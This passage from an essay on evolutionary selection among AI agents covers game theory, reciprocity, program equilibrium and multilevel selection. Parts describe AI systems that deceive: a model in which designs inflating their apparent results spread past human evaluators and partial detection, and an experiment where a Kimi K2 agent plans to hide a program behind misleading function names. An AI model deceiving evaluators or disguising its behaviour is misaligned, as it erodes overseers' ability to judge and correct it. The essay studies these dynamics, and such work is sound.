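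Boudry also responds to the worry that people will have to judge AI systems by their behaviour, pointing out that breeders always worked this way. But dogs don't know what a breeder is looking for. Boudry and Friederich accept that a sufficiently aware AI system might know, and might hide traits that would get it rejected. They consider this objection nearly circular, because a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had some. They argue that selection could create such aims only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and developers failed to notice the trend and select against it.

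In the later essay, Boudry argues that real deception requires something to be at stake. A moth with deceptive wing markings is more likely to pass on its genes, he says, whereas nothing about a deployed language model's future depends on whether it fools anyone. This seems wrong for at least some models. If people keep the models they rate highly, and a model gets higher ratings by making its work look better than it is, then fooling people affects which models survive.

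### A model in which people control selection

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power to give each system's descendants. That amount is the system's fitness. In this model, people therefore control selection completely, as in domestication, but they can't control which new designs the systems propose.

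Harris treats possible AI designs as an endlessly branching tree. Unlike biological mutations, which are mostly small and roughly reversible, a single step in this tree can be large, and no line of descent returns to an earlier design. A system's long-run success then depends on how well its descendants do, so a mediocre system that designs excellent successors will eventually have more descendants than an excellent system whose successors are mediocre.

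Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. If every system designs just one successor, and each is worse than the last, fitness keeps falling because people have nothing better to choose.

Harris therefore adds a condition called η-locking. Every system must have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which is a successor that has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the best design so far, even if every new design is worse.

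Suppose a system has enough computing power to produce two successors on average. Of these successors, 5% are locked copies and the rest are poor designs that leave one successor each. The locked copies double every generation while the number of poor designs stays the same. Locked copies make up 63% of the population after five more generations and 98% after ten. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, nearly the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness any line of designs can reach.

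High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two independently inherited parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Total fitness is highest when both parts are, so under η-locking with bounded fitness, selection pushes capability and deception to their maximum together.

Suppose two designs are equally capable and evaluators give each 8 units of computing power for its work, but one gets a ninth unit by making its results look better than they are. If both designs copy themselves in proportion to the computing power they receive, the deceptive one gains 12.5% on the honest one every generation. Starting from 1% of the population, it reaches about 53% after 40 generations and 92% after 60. It can spread this way even if it has no wish to deceive and the evaluators keep control of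 the computing power throughout.

If evaluators in the example caught more than one in nine of the deceptive copies and gave those nothing, the honest design would win. Boudry expects something like this, because AI companies respond to apparent deception by retraining their models. But a subtler design that evaluators caught only 5% of the time would earn 8.55 units on average and still spread. Harris's model leaves out such reactions, because it assumes that people don't change their criteria in response to what AI systems do and that AI systems don't adapt to people.

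The model also leaves out communication, alliances and strategic interaction between AI systems, as well as designs that combine parts of several earlier ones. Capability and deception might not be independent, since more capable systems may be better at deceiving. Harris therefore calls the conclusions provisional.

One of these conclusions is that people could reduce selection for deception by allocating computing power according to automated, objective tests. Systems might still exploit loopholes in the tests, but they would gain nothing by fooling human judges.

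Objective tests would not solve the problem of rival users. Job completion time is an objective measure, but selecting for faster completion favours assistants that flood the service. If taking from other users improves measured performance, selection should increase that behaviour much as it increases deception. Harris's proof does not cover this case, because an assistant's fitness depends on what the other assistants do. In the public goods game, however, defecting has the same advantage whatever the others do, so the comparison with deception is reasonable there.

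### Testing whether people screen out harm to others

Boudry's evidence that human selection works includes a report that newer models do better on alignment tests and that commercial pressure has encouraged companies to develop better alignment tools. This evidence is relevant to third parties only to the extent that the tests measure harm to them. A model could get a perfect score for honesty and obedience towards its user and still overload a service that other people need.

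A more direct test would offer people two agents that serve them equally well, one of which does more harm to others. If people who know about the harm choose the harmful agent as often as the other, they are not screening it out. Researchers could then make the harmful agent gradually better for its user, to see how much people will give up to spare others. Hiding the harm from half the participants would help to show whether people choose harmful agents because they do not know about the harm or because they do not care. A warning label might help only if they do not know.

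Choices in a real market would be stronger evidence. If users' choices protect third parties, an agent should lose users when its harm to others becomes public, even if it still serves its own users well. If its popularity depends only on what it does for its users, they aren't screening out agents that harm others.

Developers might do it instead, so researchers would also have to follow what changes from one version to the next. Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess the whole system around a model, including whether it has what evolution requires. Such an assessment could record who copies the agents, what they measure, and whether anyone measures the harm to outsiders. Suppose an agent has been overloading websites whose owners aren't customers of its developer. If the next version sends fewer requests even though nobody has sued the developer or blocked the agent, that is evidence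 that the developer was screening for harm to others. If the change comes only after the websites block the agent, the websites did the screening, and people who can't block an agent still have no protection.

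## The argument that the outcome depends on who meets whom

On the third view, selection has no fixed tendency towards or away from harmful agents. The same agents, serving the same users, could become more or less cooperative depending on whom they deal with, how often, and what they can find out about one another.

This view comes partly from evolutionary biology. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes five mechanisms that can reverse the advantage defectors have when everyone meets at random. *Human cooperation* (2013) defines such a mechanism as an "interaction structure", which covers both how individuals meet and how they compete to reproduce.

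The other source is cooperative AI, a research programme on how AI systems with different goals could work together. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), they would need to understand one another, communicate, make commitments, and have institutions such as norms and laws.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, show how much the structure of an interaction can matter. In their example, two agents both want a good service, but a small bonus for undercutting is enough to ruin it. Each agent provides half of the service and chooses a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality. If they chose the same quality, they split the bonus. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But if one drops to 6, it gets 10. The other then does better by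 dropping to 5, and so on until both choose 0 and get 2 each.

### Assortment

The central quantity in this theory is *assortment*, the tendency of cooperators to meet cooperators more often than defectors do. Suppose agents meet in pairs. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, while a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Assortment, r, is the difference between two probabilities:

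r = P(partner cooperates, given that I cooperate) − P(partner cooperates, given that I defect)

The average payoffs are:

- cooperator: b × P(partner cooperates, given that I cooperate) − c
- defector: b × P(partner cooperates, given that I defect)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives rb − c, so cooperation spreads when rb > c. Biologists call a condition of this form Hamilton's rule and disagree about whether it is a general law.

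If cooperating takes c = 1 from an agent and gives its partner b = 3, cooperators earn more than defectors only when r exceeds c/b, or 1/3. If cooperators meet other cooperators 70% of the time and defectors meet cooperators 30% of the time, r is the difference between the two rates, 0.4. Cooperators then earn 1.1 on average and defectors earn 0.9. The whole benefit goes to the partner, whereas contributors in the public goods game get a share back, so here even a pair faces a dilemma.

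### Why shared code is not enough

Running many agents on the same few models does not give cooperation an advantage if the agents meet at random. Suppose models A, B and C each have a third of the market. A third of all encounters are then between copies of the same model, but r is still zero. If A cooperates while B and C defect, an A agent meets a cooperator a third of the time, and so does a B agent. The A agents earn 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0 on average, the others earn 1, and users switch away from A.

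Copies help A only if A agents meet them more often than other agents do. Suppose half of every agent's encounters are with copies of its own model, perhaps because they happen on the developer's platform, and the other half are random. An A agent then meets A agents two-thirds of the time, and a B agent meets them one-sixth of the time. That makes r = 1/2, so A agents earn 1 and the others earn 0.5.

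Even this assumes that copies of a model behave alike, but users can give them different instructions. The value of r depends on whether the partners cooperate, which a shared model predicts only roughly.

The developer of A faces a different choice from A's users, because retraining A to defect changes all the copies together, and they lose what they were giving one another. With random meetings and b = 6, A agents earn 6/3 − 1 = 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect like everyone else, so cooperation is better for A's users as a group. But users of B and C earn 2 when A cooperates, and anyone who copies the most successful neighbour still leaves A. A developer with a good reason to train its model to cooperate could therefore lose customers by doing so.

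Philosophers have a related dispute about how an agent should reason when it meets a near-copy of itself. As Conitzer and Oesterheld explain, evidential decision theory favours cooperating, because an agent that cooperates can expect its copy to do the same. Causal decision theory favours defecting, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Whichever theory is right, selection depends on the payoffs the agents receive. If A agents can recognise their copies and cooperate only with them, they earn 2 in a third of their encounters and 0 in the rest, while all other agents earn 0. A's advantage here comes from recognising copies, so a defector would gain by passing as one.

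### Repeated dealings, reputation and networks

Agents can also create assortment by how they respond to one another, even if they meet at random. In *direct reciprocity*, agents help those who have helped them. The best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first meeting and then copies the partner's last move.

If two agents meet again with probability w after each meeting, they meet 1/(1 − w) times on average. Among tit-for-tat agents, a cooperator's partner always cooperates, but a defector's partner cooperates only in the first meeting, which is a fraction 1 − w of the total. So r = 1 − (1 − w) = w, and rb > c becomes Nowak's condition for direct reciprocity, w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, w has to exceed 1/3, which means the agents have to meet more than 1.5 times on average.

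That requirement is easy to meet, but it only lets an established population of tit-for-tat agents keep defectors out. Rare tit-for-tat agents mostly meet defectors and lose 1 each time. To start spreading, they have to make up more than half of the population if w is 1/2, but only about 6% if w is 0.9.

Tit-for-tat also works badly when agents make mistakes, since one accidental defection can start a long run of retaliation. In software, a lost message can look like a refusal to help. Nowak describes a more generous version that forgives a defection with probability 1 − c/b, or two-thirds with these numbers.

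Reputation works in a similar way. In *indirect reciprocity*, an agent helps partners who have helped others and refuses those with a bad record. If q is the probability that a partner knows an agent's record, a defector gets help in only a fraction 1 − q of encounters. That makes r = q, so q must also exceed 1/3.

Networks can produce assortment without memory. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, by Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, models individuals who each interact only with their k neighbours. A cooperator loses c for each neighbour, and each neighbour gains b. When a random individual dies, its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves. Copies therefore end up next to each other, and cooperators form clusters. Selection then favours cooperation if b/c > k, at least when the population is much larger than k and the game has only a small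 effect on fitness. If b = 3 and c = 1, for example, each individual must have fewer than three neighbours, as in a ring, for selection to favour cooperation.

The result also depends on how strategies spread, so predicting the outcome for AI agents requires knowing whom users copy and when, as well as who deals with whom. The rule b/c > k would suit users who abandon an assistant and then choose among their neighbours' assistants. If users instead compare their own assistant with their neighbours' and may keep it, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2, and b = 3 is too small even on a ring. If successful individuals are chosen to reproduce and each copy replaces a random neighbour, Ohtsuki and colleagues find that selection never favours cooperation.

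Nowak's list also includes kin selection and competition between groups, which raise disputes of their own.

### Large anonymous groups

Reciprocity weakens in large groups partly because the same two agents seldom meet again. Suppose an agent deals with a random partner out of 1,000 each time, and each encounter carries a 1% chance that a developer or user will replace one of the two agents. The chance that a given pair meets again before a replacement is about 9%, far below the 33% that direct reciprocity requires. The chance would exceed 33% if there were fewer than about 200 possible partners.

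Group size matters even more when agents share a resource. An assistant on the shared service can't slow down only the assistants that flooded the service, because any capacity it leaves free is available to all of them. It can retaliate only by no longer holding back, which also hurts the cooperators. Suppose each assistant cooperates only if all the others did in the previous round, and each has a 1% chance per round of sending too many requests by mistake. A group of ten gets through a round without a mistake 90% of the time, a group of 100 only 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost never.

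Anonymity also removes reputation. If an agent can take a new name whenever its record gets bad, partners may know the records of honest agents but learn nothing about defectors. Honest newcomers then look just like renamed defectors, so agents that refuse to help strangers shut out both.

A large population doesn't always undermine direct reciprocity. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated agents on simple networks and found that direct reciprocity did better than reputation even in larger populations if memory was unlimited. When memory was flawed, reputation could replace it, and reputation worked best when information came from mutual acquaintances. Software can keep far better records than animals can, but those records help only if a name still refers to the same agent.

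Cooperation can also collapse suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network and others punish the defector. As conditions in the model gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain cooperation fell abruptly from everyone to nobody. A market of agents could therefore seem cooperative until shortly before cooperation collapsed.

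### Reading each other's programs

Software agents, unlike animals, can inspect a partner's program before dealing with it. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz built on this to define *program equilibrium*. Each principal submits a program, and each program reads the other's code and then chooses whether to cooperate. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither principal could do better by submitting a different one while the other principal's program stayed the same.

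The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both principals submit it, each gets 2. If only one does, the program defects and the other principal gets at most 0. Cooperation is therefore in each principal's interest, even if they are strangers who meet only once.

This equilibrium is fragile because one extra space in the code could make two cooperative programs defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a more robust program that cooperates immediately 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When the program plays against itself, it starts a chain of nested simulations, which ends after about 100 steps on average because each simulation has a 1% chance of cooperating immediately. The final simulation cooperates, and every program above it copies that choice.

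Another program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A theorem in logic shows that two copies of this program will both find a proof and cooperate if they can search long enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's.

Simulation can build trust in other dealings too. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study this possibility in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, for cases where simulating costs something. Suppose one agent can send $10 to another, the amount triples on the way, and the recipient decides how much to return. A selfish recipient would return nothing, so a cautious sender sends nothing. But if the sender can simulate the recipient first, a recipient that receives $30 can't be sure the money is real. It may do better to return some of it, in case this is only the sender's test.

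Program equilibrium makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) recounts Tennenholtz's result that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that leave each side better off than the worst the other could force on it. With b = 3 and c = 1, for example, one agent could always cooperate while the other cooperates 40% of the time. The first agent's principal would then gain 0.2 and the second's would gain 2.6.

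*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) tested which equilibrium selection would reach among eight simple programs, some of which searched for proofs about their opponents. The simulations also used b = 3 and c = 1, random matching and the replicator equation. When the programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Under the same equation, cooperators almost went extinct in the opening section, where agents could not make their choices depend on their partners.

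Duclaux and colleagues then restricted what the programs could learn. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program's information removes. When programs needed to be at least 80% sure before they cooperated, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency, but every simulated population cooperated at 48%. The sharp threshold depends on an assumption about an open problem in logic, but high transparency still led to cooperation without that assumption.

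They also prove a limit that seems serious for real agents. If both principals can always substitute programs that behave differently but look the same to the other side, reading programs leaves the stable outcomes the same as in the original game. A company could publish all the code around its model and still leave others unable to tell how the model will behave. Testing helps only if the model can't distinguish a test from a real encounter.

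### Language models in open-source games

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether language models could use this kind of transparency. Models read 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard two-player social dilemma, and predicted whether each would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time without the programs' descriptive names and comments, and 84% of the time when nearly every name in the code was meaningless.

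Agents running on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. After each match, they saw the opponent's code and could rewrite their own. Some had instructions simply to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive when that helped them. One deceptive agent planned to write a program that searched through its opponent's possible replies, and to disguise this with function names that suggested a much simpler strategy. Overall, the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents.

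The study put the average payoffs into the replicator equation to see which agents would spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative agents or the deceptive ones, depending on the starting mix. In the study's other game, the Coin Game, players move around a grid and gain 1 for any coin they take, but the opponent loses 2 if the coin is the opponent's colour. The plain score-maximisers took over that game from every starting mix.

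The same three sets of instructions fared differently in different games, which fits the third position well. The results are weaker evidence that reading code produces cooperation. The programs relied on their opponents' code most in the first match and then increasingly on the history of play, so ordinary reciprocity may have produced much of the cooperation. The labels also describe the agents' instructions rather than their behavior, so a population of "deceptive" agents might still cooperate a good deal.

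A smaller experiment addressed the problem of identical code by having pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently write programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. This is encouraging, but the instructions also suggested that the programs start by cooperating and fall back on tit-for-tat.

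### What this position predicts

Small, repeated dealings should favour agents that reciprocate. Suppose two firms' purchasing agents trade every week and, after each trade, have a 95% chance of trading again. If the firms in such a market copy whichever agents earn most, tit-for-tat agents can spread once they make up about 3% of the population. An agent that cheats its partners gains once and then loses their cooperation. The firms' customers might not benefit, since cooperating agents could also keep prices high.

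When many agents deal with each other anonymously, the prediction is close to Hendrycks's. Thousands of unnamed assistants on a shared service have almost no chance to repay one another, no records to consult and no way to inspect each other's programs. Assortment is therefore near zero, and the assistants that flood the service should spread.

Researchers could test this by keeping the models, the users and the payoffs the same and changing only whether agents have lasting names and meet again. Who meets whom would matter less than this position claims if aggressive agents spread just as fast in both conditions, or if users rejected them equally often in both.

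## How strong competition between groups must be

Cooperators can decline relative to defectors within every group and still become more common overall if the groups with many cooperators grow fast enough. This could allow cooperation to spread in large anonymous populations, where agents can't recognise one another or return favours.

*Within-group selection* means differences in fitness between members of the same group, and *between-group selection* means differences in success between whole groups. *Multilevel selection* is the two together. They conflict in a social dilemma, because within-group selection favours defectors while between-group selection favours groups with many cooperators.

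### The two-level Price equation

The Price equation, the general formula for changes in a trait's average, has a two-level version that separates the effects of the two kinds of selection. Suppose a population consists of equally large groups. For each group i, let

- pᵢ be the fraction of its members that cooperate,
- Wᵢ be its members' average fitness, here the number of copies that each leaves, and
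- Δpᵢ be the change in pᵢ over one generation.

Let p and W be the averages of pᵢ and Wᵢ over all groups. Groups with higher fitness contribute more copies to the next generation, so the new overall fraction of cooperators is the average of Wᵢ(pᵢ + Δpᵢ), divided by W. Subtracting p and multiplying by W gives:

W Δp = (average of Wᵢpᵢ − Wp) + average of WᵢΔpᵢ

The expression in brackets is the covariance of Wᵢ and pᵢ, which is positive when groups with more cooperators have higher fitness. The other term is an average of covariances too. For each member of a group, let w be its fitness and let z be 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. The same reasoning, applied to members instead of groups, shows that WᵢΔpᵢ equals the covariance of w and z inside group i. So:

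W Δp = Cov(Wᵢ, pᵢ) + average of Covᵢ(w, z)

In words, mean fitness times the change in the frequency of cooperators equals the between-group covariance plus the average within-group covariance. This identity holds for any population in which copies behave like their originals, but it cannot be used to predict the change without the fitness values.

Suppose two groups of ten play the public goods game with b = 3 and c = 1, and fitness is 1 plus the payoff. One group starts with eight cooperators and the other with two.

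| | Eight cooperators | Two cooperators | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Fitness of a cooperator | 2.4 | 0.6 | |
| Fitness of a defector | 3.4 | 1.6 | |
| Average fitness | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Cooperators after | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Cooperation falls in both groups but rises overall, because the more cooperative group leaves 26 copies and the other leaves 14. The between-group covariance is +0.18 and the average within-group covariance is −0.16. Dividing their sum, 0.02, by the mean fitness of 2 gives the overall rise of 0.01.

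The result is sensitive to small changes in group composition. If one cooperator and one defector swap groups, the groups start with seven and three cooperators. The between-group covariance falls to 0.08, the within-group covariance becomes −0.21, and overall cooperation drops from 0.50 to 0.435.

For this game, the Price equation simplifies to a condition on how unevenly cooperators are spread across groups. Cooperation increases when

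Var(pᵢ) / [p(1 − p)] > c/b

The left-hand side is 0.36 in the 8–2 case and 0.16 in the 7–3 case, and c/b is 1/3, so the condition holds only in the 8–2 case. The left-hand side also equals the assortment, r, if an agent's partner can be any member of its group, including itself. The condition is therefore rb > c again. Partly for this reason, *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (Lehmann, Keller and colleagues, 2007) treats the two as one process.

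### Why groups have to re-form or replace one another

The gain in the 8–2 example doesn't last if the two groups keep growing side by side. Over the next generations, the overall fraction of cooperators rises from 0.51 to 0.53, then falls to 0.51, 0.43, 0.31 and 0.18. The more cooperative group soon makes up almost the whole population, which leaves little difference between groups for selection to act on, while defectors continue to increase their share within that group.

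Mixing everyone together and forming new groups helps cooperation only if the new groups differ enough. When groups form at random from a large population, r is 1/n, where n is the group size. Random groups of ten therefore have r = 0.1, far below the 1/3 that cooperation needs in this game. To reach 1/3, the new groups would have to form from very few founders, or cooperators would have to seek each other out. Alternatively, successful groups could replace unsuccessful ones while keeping their own mix of members intact.

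Biologists have measured these quantities in bacteria. De Vargas Roditi, Boyle and Xavier (2013), in *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait*, engineered a strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* whose cooperation they could turn up or down. The bacteria cooperate by secreting a substance that lets a colony slide over a soft surface, and neighbours that secrete nothing can slide too. A colony of secretors reached the edge of a nine-centimetre dish within a day, while a colony of non-secretors stayed within about one centimetre.

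That is a very large group benefit, yet the secretors' share fell in every mixed colony. De Vargas Roditi and colleagues then calculated what would happen if colonies with different mixes grew separately and the bacteria were pooled afterwards. Starting from an even split, secretors gained overall only if r exceeded 0.53, and they could take over only if it exceeded about 0.84. For chance alone to produce assortment of 0.84, colonies would have to start from an average of 0.65 cells each.

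Part of the difficulty was that colonies with more than half secretors grew little better than colonies with half. The natural strain avoids much of the problem by secreting only when it has carbon to spare, so secreting takes little from its own growth. Similarly, an assistant on a shared service could limit its use only when the service is busy, with little disadvantage to its user.

How long groups compete also matters. De Vargas Roditi and colleagues also simulated a kind of cooperation that makes colonies grow faster without increasing their final size. Those cooperators lost at every level of assortment when colonies competed for 48 hours, because the slower colonies had time to catch up. Cooperation that only speeds up a platform's growth could likewise give it no advantage if selection between platforms happens only after the others have reached the same size.

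### Many small groups or a few large ones

In 2006 the theoretical biologists Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak published a simple rule in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their model has m groups with at most n members each. Members play a game in which a cooperator gives up a payoff of c so that a partner gains b, and members with higher payoffs reproduce more. Offspring stay in their parent's group. When a group grows beyond n, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two and another random group disappears.

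If splits are rare, payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction and nobody migrates, selection favours cooperation when

b/c > 1 + n/m

Because splits are rare, one type usually takes over a group before the group divides. A lone cooperator must first take over its group by luck, which gets harder as n grows because selection within the group works against it. An all-cooperator group then splits more often than the others. This advantage has more chances to affect the outcome when there are many groups to replace.

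The rule is very sensitive to how a population is divided. The table shows the same 10,000 agents in three arrangements.

| Number of groups | Size of each | b/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 101 |

With b = 3 and c = 1, selection favours cooperation in the first two arrangements but not in the last. Group size also matters in simulations with language-model agents, sometimes for different reasons.

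"Favours" here means only that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a variant with no effect on fitness would be. In a population of 10,000 agents, any chance above one in 10,000 meets that definition.

Traulsen and Nowak's rule also assumes that selection on individuals and selection on groups are equally sensitive to payoffs. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) gives a related formula in which these sensitivities can differ. When they are equal, the formula reduces to b/c > 1 + (n − 1)/(m − 2), which is nearly the same rule if there are many groups. For ten groups of 1,000, b/c must exceed about 126, compared with 101 under Traulsen and Nowak's rule. If b/c is only 3, selection between those ten groups would have to be about 62 times as strong as selection between individuals.

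### The threshold in a large population

With very many, very large groups, luck stops mattering and a single equation can describe the whole population. Let x be the fraction of cooperators in a group, and let f(t, x) describe how common groups with that composition are at time t. Cooperators in such a group earn π_C(x), defectors earn π_D(x), and the group's average payoff is G(x). Cooney and colleagues use this equation:

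∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x [x(1 − x)(π_C(x) − π_D(x)) f] + λf [G(x) − average payoff of all groups]

The ∂/∂x term describes within-group selection, which moves each mixed group towards full defection at the rate given by the ordinary replicator equation. This rate is very low when nearly everyone in the group cooperates.

The λ term describes between-group selection. Groups that earn more than average become more common, and those that earn less become rarer. Each new group is an exact copy of a successful one and replaces another group.

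The number λ is the strength of between-group selection relative to within-group selection. *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney, 2018) derives λ from three quantities: how often groups replace one another compared with individuals, how strongly payoffs affect a group's success, and how strongly they affect an individual's. Rare group replacement can therefore have the same effect as frequent replacement if payoffs affect a group's success more strongly.

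Cooperation survives in the long run only if λ exceeds a threshold:

λ* = θ × [π_D(1) − π_C(1)] / [G(1) − G(0)]

The numerator contains the individual incentive to defect in a group of cooperators. The denominator is how much more a group gains from full cooperation than from full defection. θ measures how rare highly cooperative groups are at the start. If every mix of cooperators and defectors is equally common, 10% of groups have more than 90% cooperators, and θ = 1. If only 1% of groups are that cooperative, and the share falls another hundredfold each time the maximum fraction of defectors is cut tenfold, θ = 2.

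A rough calculation shows why the threshold has this form. In a nearly all-cooperator group, the fraction of defectors grows at rate c. A group that is still very cooperative at time t must therefore have started with very few defectors, and the share of groups that started with few enough shrinks in proportion to e^(−cθt). All-cooperator groups outgrow all-defector groups by a factor of e^(λ(b − c)t). Cooperation survives if this factor grows faster than the share of very cooperative groups shrinks, which requires λ(b − c) > cθ.

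With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Below it, every group ends up with only defectors and earns nothing. Above it, the average payoff settles at 2 − 1/λ, which is 1 at λ = 1, 1.5 at λ = 2 and 1.9 at λ = 10. Even when between-group selection is twice as strong as within-group selection (λ = 2), a quarter of all agents still defect.

The threshold depends heavily on the starting population, and at θ = 2 it doubles to 1. If no group begins with more than 90% cooperators, cooperation eventually dies out however strong the competition between groups is, because nothing in the equation can raise the fraction of cooperators inside a group. Real populations have mutation, luck and people who try new things, so this conclusion is too pessimistic for them. But it does show that between-group selection can sustain cooperation only if some groups are very cooperative.

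### Combining group competition with other mechanisms

Competition between groups can be weaker if agents within each group tend to interact with their own type. With assortment r, the threshold becomes θ(c − rb)/(b − c). For the same numbers as before, an assortment of 0.2 lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2. At r = 1/3 the threshold reaches zero, and assortment alone can sustain cooperation.

In a single group on a network, cooperation is generally easier to sustain when agents have fewer neighbours. Cooney and colleagues find that this can reverse when groups also compete. At λ = 2 and θ = 1, cooperation in well-mixed groups requires b/c above 1.5. On a network where neighbours compete to fill vacancies, the requirement rises slightly to 1.55 if each agent has only three neighbours. It is lowest, at about 1.48, with seven or eight. These differences are small, but advice based on single groups may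 not carry over to groups that compete.

Competition between groups is most effective when cooperation can sustain itself once it is common. Cooney (2019), in *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas*, studied stag hunts, games in which cooperating is the best strategy if enough others cooperate. In these games, any between-group selection, however weak, eventually leads to full cooperation if some groups start above the tipping point. Reciprocity can turn a social dilemma into a stag hunt, since tit-for-tat agents may need a majority before they can spread within a group. Competition between groups could spread them from groups where they have a majority to groups where they don't.

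When competition between groups is weak, moderately helpful agents may leave the population better off than very helpful ones. Greater effort makes cooperative groups more productive, but it also gives defectors more to exploit. Cooney and colleagues consider a game in which an agent gains ten times its partner's effort and loses its own effort times its partner's. Two agents who make the same effort do best at 5, earning 25 each. Suppose defectors make no effort and θ = 1. At λ = 1, cooperators with an effort of 5 die out and everyone earns nothing, whereas cooperators with an effort of 2.5 survive and the average payoff is 12.5. At λ = 4, the average payoff is highest when cooperators' effort is 4.

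### The shadow of lower-level selection

In the games so far, groups do best when everyone cooperates. But cooperators sometimes duplicate each other's work. Two assistants who carefully check the same shared document will find many of the same errors, so a group might do better if a few members didn't check at all.

Cooney and colleagues represent this with a synergy, d, an amount added to the payoff of each of two cooperators when they meet. A negative d means that two cooperators produce less together than their separate contributions would suggest. The average payoff in a group is then

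G(x) = (b − c)x + dx²

With b = 3, c = 1 and d = −1.5, the best group has two-thirds cooperators and earns 0.67, while an all-cooperator group earns 0.5. Even very strong competition between groups doesn't produce groups of the best kind.

The threshold rises to 5, ten times its value without the negative synergy, because the individual incentive to defect among cooperators rises from 1 to 2.5 while the group's gain from full cooperation falls from 2 to 0.5. Above the threshold, the average payoff is 0.5 − 2.5/λ, which is 0.25 at λ = 10 and 0.45 at λ = 50, and approaches 0.5 as λ grows without limit. In that limit, the population gathers around groups with one-third cooperators, half the share that would maximize the group's average payoff. Those groups earn 0.5, the same as an all-cooperator group.

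Cooney and colleagues call this the "shadow of lower-level selection". A group with two-thirds cooperators multiplies quickly, but it and its copies keep losing cooperators. New two-thirds groups can only come from groups with more cooperators, which are losing them too. Eventually they all come from groups made up almost entirely of cooperators, which change very slowly, so the population can't grow faster in the long run than those groups do.

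In *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, Cooney and Mori (2021) prove the same limit for a broad class of payoffs in which defectors always have the advantage inside a group and all-cooperator groups beat all-defector groups. They also give conditions under which one kind of group takes over when groups play by different rules. The outcome depends on a kind of long-run growth rate, λG(1) minus θ times the incentive to defect. A platform that uses some of its users' gains for enforcement could therefore displace a more productive one if enforcement reduces the incentive to defect enough.

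However, the shadow depends on groups being large and copying themselves exactly. Boza and Számadó (2010), in *Beneficial laggards*, simulated groups of five, modelled on lions that hunt together, in which a hunt succeeds only if enough members take part. Competition between groups selected for close to the number of hunters needed, not for the maximum. In the version with fixed locations and no competition between individuals, cooperation settled exactly at that number. Chance variation among small groups can keep producing good mixes after selection has eroded the old ones. The shadow is therefore a greater concern for a platform with a million agents than for a team of five.

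### When groups compete head to head

In the models above, a group's growth depends on how its payoff compares with the average. But firms and platforms often win by beating a particular rival. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2024) models this kind of competition as contests between pairs of groups. A copy of the winner replaces the loser, and groups with higher payoffs are more likely to win.

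This separates two things that the earlier λ combined. In the contest model, λ measures only how often contests occur, relative to how strongly payoffs drive selection inside groups. How much payoffs affect the result of a contest is a separate quantity. If an all-cooperator group beats an all-defector group with probability P, the threshold becomes

λ* = θ × [π_D(1) − π_C(1)] / (2P − 1)

In the game with b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, the threshold for the relative rate of contests is 10 if P is 55%, 2 if P is 75%, and 1 if cooperative groups always win. Alexiou and Cooney prove that cooperation dies out below the threshold in this game. Their simulations support the conjecture that it survives above the threshold.

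Unlike in the earlier model, the threshold in this example can't fall below 1. In the earlier model, cooperation could survive even if groups rarely replaced one another, as long as payoffs had a strong enough effect on which group replaced which. In head-to-head contests, a group can't do better than win every time, so contests that happen too rarely can't sustain cooperation, however decisive they are.

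In simulations of a game where groups do best with 75% cooperators, strong competition between groups brought the population to only about 50% cooperators. A group at that 50% level has an even chance of winning against a group made up entirely of cooperators.

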